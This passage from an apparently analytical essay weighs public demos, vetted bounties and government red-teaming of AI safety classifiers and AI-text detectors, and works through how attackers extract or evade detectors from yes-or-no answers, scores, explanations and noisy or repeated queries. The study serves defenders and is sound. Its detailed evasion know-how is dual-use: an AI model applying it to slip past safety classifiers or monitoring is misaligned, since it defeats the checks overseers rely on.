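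Nicks and colleagues' attack needed a score that showed which of two texts looked more human to the detector. Visitors to a chatbot demo usually get no score, so the experiment is stronger evidence against publishing a detector's scores than against holding demos. However, attackers can still learn from yes-or-no answers over thousands of queries.

### What a demo adds to the product

The claim that attackers couldn't learn the same things elsewhere is much harder to defend. The Princeton team pointed out that anyone with an SDMI player could have used it as a checker, and it would have been faster and more informative than the checker on SDMI's website. The team thought the contest had made the attack unrealistically difficult.

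A chatbot's customers can already see when they are blocked and try again, so a demo matters only for what it offers beyond that. The table compares a typical demo with an ordinary product from an attacker's point of view.

| Feature | Public demo | Ordinary product | What the attacker gains from the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Visitors may attack | The terms of service usually forbid it | Little, since a criminal will ignore the terms |
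| Cost | Usually free | A subscription or a charge per query, sometimes even for a blocked request | Useful to casual attackers, minor for well-funded ones |
| Target questions | The owner supplies them | Attackers choose their own | Little, since attackers know what they want |
| Grader | Sometimes tells visitors whether an answer is detailed enough | None | A lot, if the demo has one |
| Frozen target | Often unchanged throughout the trial | The owner can update it at any time | More if the product changes often |
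| Bans | None for attacking | Warnings and account closures | A lot, for attacks that need many queries |
| Visibility to the owner | The owner expects nearly every query to be an attack | Attacks are mixed in with ordinary conversations | A disadvantage |

A grader like the one in Anthropic's demo gives attackers a judgment the product doesn't provide, which is whether an answer is detailed enough. Attackers could ask another AI model, but it might refuse or lack the knowledge to judge. Demo owners include a grader because honest visitors also need to know when they have succeeded, but the owners could limit it to a few submissions or grade entries after the demo has closed.

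Avoiding bans matters most to people who need many attempts. To use invented figures, suppose a company closes an account after 50 blocked requests, and an attack needs 10,000 of them. On the product, the attacker would need 200 accounts, which would cost $4,000 at $20 each, and would have to register them without revealing that one person owns them all. In a demo without limits, a single visitor could make all 10,000 attempts for free. The demo would give the attacker a much smaller advantage if the company rarely closed accounts.

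The last row of the table favours the defender. Leibowicz and colleagues note that an attacker on a large platform can hide among its many users, but a demo has little innocent traffic to hide in. If the owner keeps records, an attacker who perfects a jailbreak there leaves behind every failed version as well as the one that worked. A careful attacker would probably rather practise on the product through several accounts, or on a similar detector at home. The demo is more useful to careless attackers and to people who plan to use a jailbreak before the owner can respond.

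Attackers can sometimes learn to evade one detector by training against another. Nicks and colleagues trained a model only against OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector, which anyone can download. The model also reduced the AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69, perhaps because the two detectors have similar designs. Against GPTZero, another commercial detector, the same training made the model's output slightly easier to detect, raising the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.

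*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, an entry to a competition on evaluating AI-written text. The team trained a language model against a stand-in detector from an earlier round, and the share of its texts that escaped that detector rose from 1.5% to 98.5%. These figures don't measure how the model would do against a detector the team had never queried. The successful texts tended to use simpler language rather than a richer imitation of human writing.

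A demo gives attackers little that they couldn't get from a product already using the same detector, except the grader and freedom from bans, and the owner can limit both. But if the detector hasn't been released yet, attackers have no product to practise on, so a demo gives them a head start, provided the company later ships a detector with the same weaknesses.

### How much the knowledge is worth afterwards

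A demo's lessons may or may not apply to the product, depending on what the company changes in between. The SDMI researchers were confident they could defeat improved versions of the watermarks. They thought the problem was the overall plan, which put the same detector into a great many players owned by people who might want to take one apart.

A model that evades one AI-text detector does not always evade others. Nicks and colleagues' most successful attack was on a commercial detector called Winston, whose AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.20. The same model lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82, but the other three detectors in that test did about as well against it as before, or slightly better, and the median AUROC across all five rose from 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that weak detectors rely on peculiarities that stronger ones ignore, so beating a weak one teaches an attacker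 little about the rest. They tested only a handful of detectors, and one didn't fit the pattern. If they are right, a demo of a crude prototype reveals less about a much better successor than a demo of a nearly finished detector does.

Rivera Soto and colleagues' results also suggest that changing what a detector measures protects it better than adjusting the existing version. Their style detector still scored 0.96 against models they had trained to fool FastDetectGPT. A company that runs a demo and then ships a slightly retrained version of the same classifier shouldn't expect that much protection.

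The case for secrecy also requires that the harm from public access outweigh what the owner learns from it. Leibowicz and colleagues don't quantify either, but they give an example of what an owner can miss without outside evidence. In Facebook's $1 million Deepfake Detection Challenge, the team that ranked first on Facebook's own test videos was right about 83% of the time. On videos from real users, its accuracy fell to about 57% and it dropped to 905th place. The best detector on those videos reached only 65%, even though the people who made the videos hadn't been trying to evade detection. An owner who had kept the first detector secret and tested it only on the company's own videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. This is a good reason to seek outside evidence, but Facebook didn't need to let everyone query its detector to get it.

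SDMI learned about the weaknesses before manufacturers had built its watermarks into players, when changing course was still fairly easy. A chatbot company can update a classifier on its own servers, so it loses less if it discovers a flaw after release, which weakens the case for holding a demo early. It also weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers have less time to use what they learn from a demo.

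Secrecy is most likely to work when a detector doesn't visibly react. According to Leibowicz and colleagues, removing or labelling a post immediately gives an attacker the strongest signal. A delayed response to a whole account, without naming the post that caused it, gives a weak one. If the owner uses the results only for internal statistics, the attacker learns nothing. They also note that fraud prevention has often relied on keeping methods obscure for a time.

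A chatbot company might have one classifier that blocks messages immediately and another that quietly refers suspicious accounts to human reviewers. Any customer can already experiment with the first. A demo that reported the second classifier's verdicts would give attackers information they couldn't get from the product, so the company would have good reason to leave that classifier out.

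## The case for vetted and limited access

A company can invite selected outsiders to attack its detector instead of opening it to the whole public. Supporters of this approach would choose testers who are likely to report what they find, show them more than a public demo would, and keep their findings private until the company has fixed the detector. These testers could also probe parts that a public demo should leave out, such as a classifier that quietly refers suspicious accounts to human reviewers.

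OpenAI is a useful example because it has published terms for several such programmes and some of what government testers found in its safeguards.

### Private bounties for biology

In July 2025, OpenAI invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a product it had already released that carries out tasks on a computer. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. The prompt had to work from a fresh chat, so attackers couldn't use a long conversation to weaken the model's refusals first. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000.

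OpenAI invited biology red teamers it already trusted and took applications from others, who had to give their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered almost the same terms, except that the jailbreak had to work "without prompting moderation". This rule made the bounty a better test of the whole defence, because someone who gets the answers but sets off OpenAI's monitoring has beaten the model without beating the detector, and may soon lose the account.

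| Announced | Target | Questions | Top reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 5 | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

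The April terms come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward. In the announcement, OpenAI gives no reason for the increase and doesn't mention whether anyone had won the $25,000. It may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only because it wanted more people to look. A standing programme can also fall behind the products it is meant to protect. OpenAI's programme page (2026) still listed GPT-5.6 as the only target after the company released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, in September.

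The 2025 bounties gave participants permission, a set of questions and a reason to report, but no head start, because customers were already using both products. OpenAI learned the participants' names, which makes a leak riskier for whoever is responsible, though someone who has signed an agreement can still misuse a jailbreak.

Paying only the first winner, as OpenAI did in its first three bounties, encourages people to report quickly. But someone who finds a second, quite different jailbreak can only hope for a discretionary award. Anthropic's bounty avoids this problem by paying for each new universal jailbreak.

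### Which faults the public may look for

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public, but excluded jailbreaks. The programme covers hijacking an AI agent through text it reads, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account rules, such as evading a ban or bypassing controls on automated use.

OpenAI doesn't explain the division in detail, but says other reports may qualify if they show a direct path to harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Engineers can often fix a loophole in account rules completely, but a jailbreak exposes a weakness in a learned system, so blocking one wording may leave similar ones open. A successful biology jailbreak also gives its finder dangerous text. OpenAI has accepted the argument for open probing of ban evasion, even though bans limit how long an attacker can practise on the detector.

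The rules for hijacking attacks count only those that work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this threshold as far too high. The criticism is reasonable, since an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack about 500 agents if a criminal sent it to 10,000 of them.

According to the post, the programme had also paid only six rewards since it began in July 2025, and the recent average payout was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but suggests that too few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may define faults narrowly to save money. The payout figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

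### What government testers can see

Government testers get far more help than the public bounty offers. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received:

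- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitor, an AI model that judges whether content is dangerous
- freedom from account bans, and the option of having some safeguards switched off to test the others separately

Being able to test each check separately makes it much faster to find an attack. Suppose an attack must pass three independent checks, and one wording in ten passes each of them. A tester who sees only the final result needs about 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who can work on each check separately needs about 30, provided that the three solutions can be combined. The reduction will usually be smaller in practice, because real safeguards overlap and a change that gets past one may trigger another. Even so, a company is unlikely to want to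 offer this shortcut to everyone.

UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly every week as the institute repeatedly attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product or its policy enforcement, and others by training its classifiers further. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI concluded that it would probably have caught and banned a real attacker who tried the same thing, through its monitoring. This is good evidence for vetted testing, although it comes from the company whose safeguards were being tested.

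CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent shows the value of specialist knowledge. Its team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

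CyberScoop reports that Anthropic similarly gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers, and that they found a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI said this work required in-depth access to both companies' systems, including details of their safeguards.

Later results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks didn't appear to make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

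The difference from 2025 may be due partly to the subject. Hacking is harder to police than biology because requests from attackers and from security staff often look alike. On OpenAI's own difficult test examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. UK AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and could see the classifiers' labels in real time, so a criminal would not necessarily succeed "within hours".

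UK AISI's tests across companies show that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Several hours is still very little for a well-funded attacker who could get the same access.

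Giving outsiders access to capable models also has risks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be offline, so the models could reach the public internet. Vetting therefore has to cover a tester's security as well as its honesty.

### Who chooses the critics

The owner of a detector has a reason to prefer friendly testers. OpenAI decides who joins its private bounties and can reject a harsh critic without explaining why. Even a company acting in good faith may keep inviting people like those it already knows.

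OpenAI also hires private firms to attack its safeguards, and four of them tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release. The company values its long relationships with these firms because they can build on what they learned from earlier models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment to outside assessors never depends on their results. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

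Independent selection would answer the objection better. A university, a government body or a group of researchers could choose the participants, and the company could refuse someone only for a stated security reason. None of OpenAI's published bounty terms provides for this.

Government institutes choose their own staff and have public money. UK AISI has £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But companies still decide which governments can test their models. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

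### Talented people without credentials

Asking bounty applicants about their affiliation and experience may discourage the people open contests are good at finding. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena would have had little to put on OpenAI's 2025 form. Applying has since become easier. Applicants to the July 2026 programme give their name, affiliation and experience, with no mention of a 150-word plan, and the programme accepts applications continuously.

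A better way to choose testers would be to let anyone attack a harmless stand-in, such as a chatbot told not to reveal the ending of a novel, and invite the most successful attackers to test the real detector. Gray Swan already does something similar by hiring contractors from among its contestants. OpenAI doesn't describe any such route into its biology bounties, although the published terms don't rule out inviting people who have done well elsewhere.

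A small group may also miss an unusual attack even if every member is skilled. Suppose one person in 200 would think of a particular trick. If 464 people take part, as in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.995⁴⁶⁴, or about 90%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. To match the larger group, each of the 20 would need to be about 22 times as likely to think of the trick. Experts may well have that advantage with technical attacks, but are less likely to have it when the trick depends on a rare language or an odd professional habit.

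The testing of GPT-6 Astra suggests why a company shouldn't rely on a few firms to find jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then took steps to block them. The two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, while the firms are described only as receiving feedback on blocking decisions, and the jailbreaks OpenAI found might not have met the criteria it set for the firms. Still, a clean result from four experienced teams didn't mean that there were no jailbreaks left to find.

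Supporters of vetted access can reply that nobody proposes it as the only test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal work, especially where testing needs specialised or classified knowledge. A company could also run an open contest on less dangerous subjects and reserve biology for vetted testers. OpenAI partly does this by running both public and private bounties, but it does not pay the public for reporting ordinary jailbreaks.

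### What non-disclosure terms hide

It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret while the company repairs its detector, and even Gray Swan's open contests withhold most successful attacks. But secrecy becomes a problem if the company never makes the repair. OpenAI's published bounty terms require participants to keep all findings and communications confidential, with no end date. A participant who reports a serious fault and sees no repair apparently can't warn the public without OpenAI's agreement.

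*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a reported flaw in language-processing systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have suggested that bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help address safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that the two bodies have also proposed good-practice principles for such programmes, based partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. Companies can ignore these recommendations.

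OpenAI has published more detail about its contracts with organisations that assess models before release. In the excerpts it chose to share, assessors need written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and anything the assessors discover by using them. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and makes an exception for non-commercial research based on a public version. The bounty agreements may differ.

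OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, so if a finding about one model's safeguards stayed secret for two years, customers could have moved to another model by the time it came out. OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. It has the final say, but it has approved public reports by several outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

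That control would be weaker if testers could publish after a fixed period. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbor under which researchers could usually disclose a flaw after 90 days, and a bounty could adopt the same limit. OpenAI doesn't advertise such a limit for its biology bounties. Vetted testers can publish quickly when their agreements allow it. For example, UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

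A fixed disclosure deadline suits ordinary software faults better than jailbreaks. Users can install a patch for a software fault, but a detector that blocks one jailbreak may still miss similar ones, so publishing the exact wording could be dangerous even after 90 days. The programme could instead require a short public description of which safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether the company had fixed it. Participants could then reveal that a fault had not been fixed without explaining how to exploit it.

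A report that private testers found three jailbreaks means little to outsiders unless they also know how many people searched, for how long and with what access. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from OpenAI, recommends that reports on outside tests state the claim being tested, the safeguards in place and the budget, including attempts, time and cost. A budget that is too small can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, and one that is too large can exaggerate the danger.

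OpenAI doesn't always supply these figures itself. The playbook describes how UK AISI built a tool that reused one universal jailbreak across many hacking requests to GPT-5.5, but not how long this took or how many attempts the institute made. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that it addressed every finding from the four private firms before launch, but it doesn't say how many findings there were.

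Anthropic has shown that a company can publish more without giving attackers instructions. For its paid testing of the separate and exchange classifiers, it reported how many serious holes were found and how many queries were made. Those totals let outsiders compare the systems, though they still have to trust Anthropic's count and its definition of a serious hole. If an independent body held the full records and confirmed the totals, outsiders would not need that trust, and the attacks could stay private.

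## How much an attacker learns from each answer

Closing a detector to the public, or admitting only chosen testers, protects it only if its answers would help an attacker. How much they help depends on what each answer reveals and how much the attacker still has to find out. This is easy to calculate for a hypothetical detector with one hidden number.

### Finding one hidden number

Suppose a detector flags every number above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker submits 0.5. If the detector flags it, the threshold is below 0.5; otherwise it is 0.5 or higher. She then keeps submitting the midpoint of the range that remains. Each answer halves that range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth.

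How much an attacker learns from each answer can be measured in bits. A reliable yes-or-no answer provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, so ten such answers give the attacker ten bits.

Now suppose the detector gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, at random. The most that each answer can carry is 1 − H(*e*) bits, where *e* is the error rate and

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

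At an error rate *e* of 0.25, each answer gives the attacker at most about 0.19 bits, so she needs at least 53 queries to collect her ten bits. The table gives the minimum number of queries for other error rates.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Fewest queries to find the threshold to one part in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 345 |
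| 48% | 0.0012 | About 8,700 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Noise in the detector's answers means an attacker needs more queries, but it doesn't stop the search unless the answers are completely random, which would also make the detector useless to its owner.

The attacker could cope with the noise by asking each of her ten questions 25 times and taking the majority answer. At a 25% error rate, that takes 250 queries and works about 97% of the time. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) builds on a method that needs fewer queries. The attacker starts by treating every position as equally likely and queries the point with half the probability on each side. With 25% errors, she then multiplies the probability of the positions consistent with the answer by 1.5 and that of the others by 0.5, and repeats. A wrong answer sets her back, but later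 answers correct it. In a search over a billion positions, simple repetition used 2.3 times as many queries as the paper's full method.

Their version also allows for answers that become less reliable close to the threshold, as a real detector's might. They compare this to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a group of animals, where the results are least clear near that dose. An attacker can often tolerate this, because she only needs a number that passes, not the exact threshold.

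### Why text takes far more queries

A typical text detector turns a message into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent its meaning and style, so an attacker has no single number to adjust. In the simplest design, the detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total is too high. The decision boundary is then a flat surface in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

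*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) estimates that an attacker needs about 2*d* log(1/*ε*) queries to copy such a detector from yes-or-no answers, where *d* is the length of the list and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. For a list of 384 numbers and an error of one in a thousand, that is several thousand queries, compared with ten for the single threshold.

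The number of queries rises only in proportion to the number of dimensions, *d*, because the boundary is flat. If the boundary could bend anywhere, the attacker might have to check every region separately. Dividing each dimension into ten steps gives 100 regions in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Neither calculation gives a realistic total for the safety classifiers that guard chatbots. These are usually language models themselves, and their boundaries are neither flat nor completely arbitrary. The attacker also has to find words that produce the list of numbers she wants to test.

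Most answers from a good detector carry much less than one bit of information. If the detector blocks 99% of an attacker's attempts, she expects each block, and the average answer gives her about 0.08 bits. A pass gives her 6.6 bits but is rare, so she learns very slowly until something gets through.

These totals apply to an attacker who wants to map the whole boundary. Finding a single jailbreak can take far fewer queries, because it requires only one input that gets past the detector.

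### Which feedback reveals the most

More detailed feedback can save the attacker many queries. Continuing the example, suppose the hidden threshold is 0.62 and the attacker submits 0.70. The table's rows are ordered from the least revealing feedback to the most, except for the last, which concerns a different question.

| Feedback | In the number example | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
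| Block or pass | Blocked | The threshold is below 0.70 |
| Which layer blocked | Blocked by the second of two checks | The number passed the first check, so only the second needs work |
| Confidence score | 0.08 over the limit | The threshold is 0.62 |
| Explanation | The nearest number that would pass is 0.62 | The threshold, and what to change to get past it |
| Grade of the output | Given only after a pass: useful or useless | Whether getting past the detector achieved anything |

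McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found that telling users which layer blocked a query makes layered safeguards easier to attack.

An attacker also learns more from a text detector when it gives a score instead of a yes or no. The flat detector with 384 inputs has 385 unknowns, one weight for each input and one constant. Each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 385 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all, according to *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. With yes-or-no answers, the attacker would need several thousand queries. Rounding the score would make the equations less exact, and not publishing it would remove them.

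A company that has to publish scores can distort them. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, did this to image classifiers, which return a probability for each of 10, 100 or 200 categories. Their method changes the probabilities as much as it can without changing which category comes first, so users still get the same top answer. Copies trained on the distorted probabilities lost between 13 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. In one case the copy was 29.7 points less accurate than a copy trained on the top answers alone, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the scores.

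The method would probably offer less protection to a detector that only blocks or passes inputs. Much of what an attacker learns from an image classifier comes from the probabilities of the runner-up categories, whereas a detector with two categories has only one number to distort. An attacker can also ignore the scores and train on the verdicts, which the method does not change.

Some explanations reveal even more than a score. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) studies attacks that use LIME and SHAP, two common tools for estimating how much each feature of an input contributed to the result. Other explanations show how the result would respond to a slight change in each input. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites an earlier attack that used such explanations to copy small neural networks, with a number of queries that didn't grow with the number of dimensions.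 That removes much of the protection text gets from having so many dimensions. A refusal that names a policy area, such as "cyber", reveals much less, since most attackers already know which policy they are trying to break.

A grade of the output reveals little about the boundary, but it helps an attacker tell which of the numbers that pass are useful. Suppose the boundary is 0.62 and only numbers above 0.55 are useful to her. She wants a number between the two, but without a grade she can't distinguish it from the useless numbers that also pass. Visitors to Anthropic's demo could get this help from its grader.

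### When the detector declines to answer

Some detectors can also decline to give a verdict, as when a fraud filter holds a payment for review. Gaikwad argues that declining to judge inputs close to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely, hinders an attacker who already knows the detector but helps one who is trying to learn it.

In Gaikwad's setting, the owner must be truthful whenever the detector gives a verdict, may withhold a verdict on only a fixed share of ordinary queries, and can't change the rule after attacks begin. For example, a filter might accept payments with a risk score below a hidden threshold and be allowed to withhold its verdict on 30% of payments. The owner can have it withhold verdicts at random, or on the 30% of payments closest to the threshold.

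A fraudster who knows the threshold wants to get a payment accepted that is just below it, where the risk is highest. If the filter declines every payment close to the threshold, she never succeeds, however often she tries. Declining at random stops only 30% of her attempts, so she soon gets a payment through.

The reverse is true for a fraudster who doesn't know the threshold. Suppose risk scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so that the filter declines to give a verdict on any payment within 0.15 of the threshold. If she submits a payment with a score of 0.5 and the filter declines to give a verdict, the threshold must lie between 0.35 and 0.65, a range of 0.3. A plain verdict would have left her with a range of 0.5, and a random decline would have taught her nothing.

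Gaikwad concedes that this simple example makes random declining look better than it is. A fraudster who chooses midpoints can still use the verdicts she does get, and needs about 14 queries on average instead of ten. Random declining slows her down much more when most queries would get the same answer wherever the boundary was, because each plain verdict then rules out few possibilities.

For these harder cases, Gaikwad calculates how the number of queries grows with *d*, a measure of the detector's complexity, and *ε*, the share of verdicts that the attacker's copy may get wrong. The number can grow as fast as *d*/*ε* when the detector declines at random, but grows as *d* log(1/*ε*) when it declines near the boundary. At an error of 1%, 1/*ε* is 100 and log₂(1/*ε*) is about 7. At 0.1%, they are 1,000 and about 10. The formulas leave out constants and some smaller factors, so these figures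 show only how quickly the gap widens as the permitted error shrinks.

The gap also depends on the data. Gaikwad finds that for flat boundaries and well-behaved data, an attacker needs about as many queries under either rule. In the proof of the faster rate, the attacker searches along lines on which the verdict changes only once. Someone who could submit any point on such a line could also search it with plain verdicts, so the advantage probably matters most to attackers who can't choose their inputs freely. Attackers of text detectors are partly in that position, because they can only submit sentences.

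#### The seven tasks

Gaikwad tested the idea on seven tasks with two possible answers each. In every task, an attacker tried to copy a simple detector with a flat boundary by sending it random queries. In one version the attacker received only the verdict, and in the other she also received a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have got the opposite verdict. The table shows the factor by which counterfactuals reduced the number of queries she needed to make a copy that disagreed with the original on 2% of new inputs.

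| Task | Numbers per input | Saving in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 68 | More than 25-fold |
| Identifying questions that ask for a number | 384 | 40-fold |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 384 | 200-fold |
| Spotting toxic comments | 384 | 200-fold |
| Separating sports news from other news | 384 | About 5-fold |
| Telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 | 784 | About 5-fold |
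| Telling a T-shirt from a pullover | 784 | About 10-fold |

Spotting toxic comments is the task closest to what a safety classifier does, and it shows one of the two largest savings. But the attacker in this comparison chose queries at random, which a competent attacker wouldn't do. On the income task, Gaikwad also tried ActiveThief, a published method that uses only verdicts but selects queries carefully. After 200 queries, its copy disagreed with the original on 5.3% of inputs, compared with 1.8% for the copy made with counterfactuals. After 1,000 queries, the figures were 0.6% and 0.1%. Counterfactuals still gave a clear advantage, but a much less dramatic one than 200-fold.

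The experiments also don't measure what an attacker gains when a detector declines to answer. Declining reveals only that the input is close to the boundary, whereas a counterfactual reveals a precise point on it. The 200-fold saving is therefore better evidence against giving detailed explanations than against declining to answer, as Gaikwad partly acknowledges.

In a separate test on the income and question tasks, Gaikwad gave attackers who already knew the boundary 50 tries each to get an input near it accepted, and ran 200 trials. The attackers always succeeded when the detector declined 30% of queries at random, and never succeeded when it declined everything near the boundary. However, "near" included about 90% of the test inputs, and a real fraud filter couldn't send that share of payments for review.

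Combining the rules doesn't help much. If the filter uses the random rule for one query in ten and the near-boundary rule for the rest, a fraudster who knows the threshold needs about 14 tries on average to get a payment accepted. Gaikwad doesn't know whether a rule that changes based on past queries could do better.

A wider zone limits what an attacker can learn, because a decline then shows her only roughly where the boundary is. But if the zone has a sharp edge at a known distance from the boundary, she can search for that edge and calculate the boundary from it. In the payment example, the filter stops accepting at exactly 0.15 below the threshold. An owner who relies on a wide zone should therefore blur its edges.

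Visitors to a public demo probably know little about the detector at first, so a special response to borderline messages would mostly help the attackers among them. Giving those messages the same notice as clearly harmful ones is safer. The safety margin around Anthropic's Fable 5 can work this way if every block looks the same.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

A company could also deliberately make the detector's answers less reliable by adding random noise. It would then have to decide whether to draw new noise for every query or keep the same noise for repeated queries.

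If a detector adds new random noise to each score, an attacker can remove most of it by averaging. Suppose a message's true score is 0.62 and the typical error is 0.1. If she submits the message 100 times and averages the scores, the typical error falls to 0.01, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. Inconsistent answers like these delayed Westfeld in the BOWS watermark contest but didn't stop him.

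*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems that predict costs and return the cheapest plan. When several plans are almost equally cheap, the proposed defence picks one at random, stores the choice and returns it whenever the same group of plans comes up again. An attacker then learns nothing new by repeating a query or changing it slightly, unless the change produces a different group of plans. If a chatbot company instead stored answers by the exact wording of the query, an attacker could get a new random draw by adding a comma.

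Another drawback of fresh noise is that an attacker can resubmit a message until it gets through. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a detector with fresh noise catches a certain harmful message 99% of the time, someone who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. With fixed noise, one such message in a hundred would always pass and the other 99 never would, so repeating them would achieve nothing.

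Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with a defence for image classifiers that adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. When an attacker could resubmit the same picture, the version that added new noise each time became steadily easier to fool, while the version with fixed noise stayed equally hard to fool. The experiment used small photographs, but the probability argument applies to any detector that gives different answers to the same input.

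Fixed noise also has drawbacks. If it causes a false positive, an honest user who resends the message gets the same refusal. If it lets a harmful message through, that message works every time, for anyone who copies it, until the company changes the detector.

If a defence adds the same noise every time, an attacker can also tune an input to that noise. Lucas and colleagues showed this with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up. When the attacker had full access to the system, DiffPure classified 88% of pictures correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with fixed noise. Most of the difference disappeared when the system alternated between two fixed patterns, and all of it disappeared with three. Fixed noise made little difference to the other two defences they tested. Visitors to a demo don't have full access, so they would find a fixed pattern harder to exploit.

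Fixed noise also makes testing easier, because a visitor can reproduce a result for the company. With fresh noise, a jailbreak that a visitor reports may fail when the company tries it, and neither side can easily tell whether the company has fixed the flaw or the visitor was just lucky.

The noise has to be random as well as fixed. Ullah and Khojasteh warn that if a company puts every score through the same formula, an attacker can work out the formula and reverse it.

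Some defences add noise only near the boundary, where answers reveal the most. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes an experiment with one such defence, which reversed 48% of its verdicts within a set distance of the boundary. After 1,000 queries, the attacker's copy scored about 62% on the framework's measure of usefulness, while the owner's detector kept about 90%. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that the defence's designers found they could extract close to 90% of the model by making many more queries.

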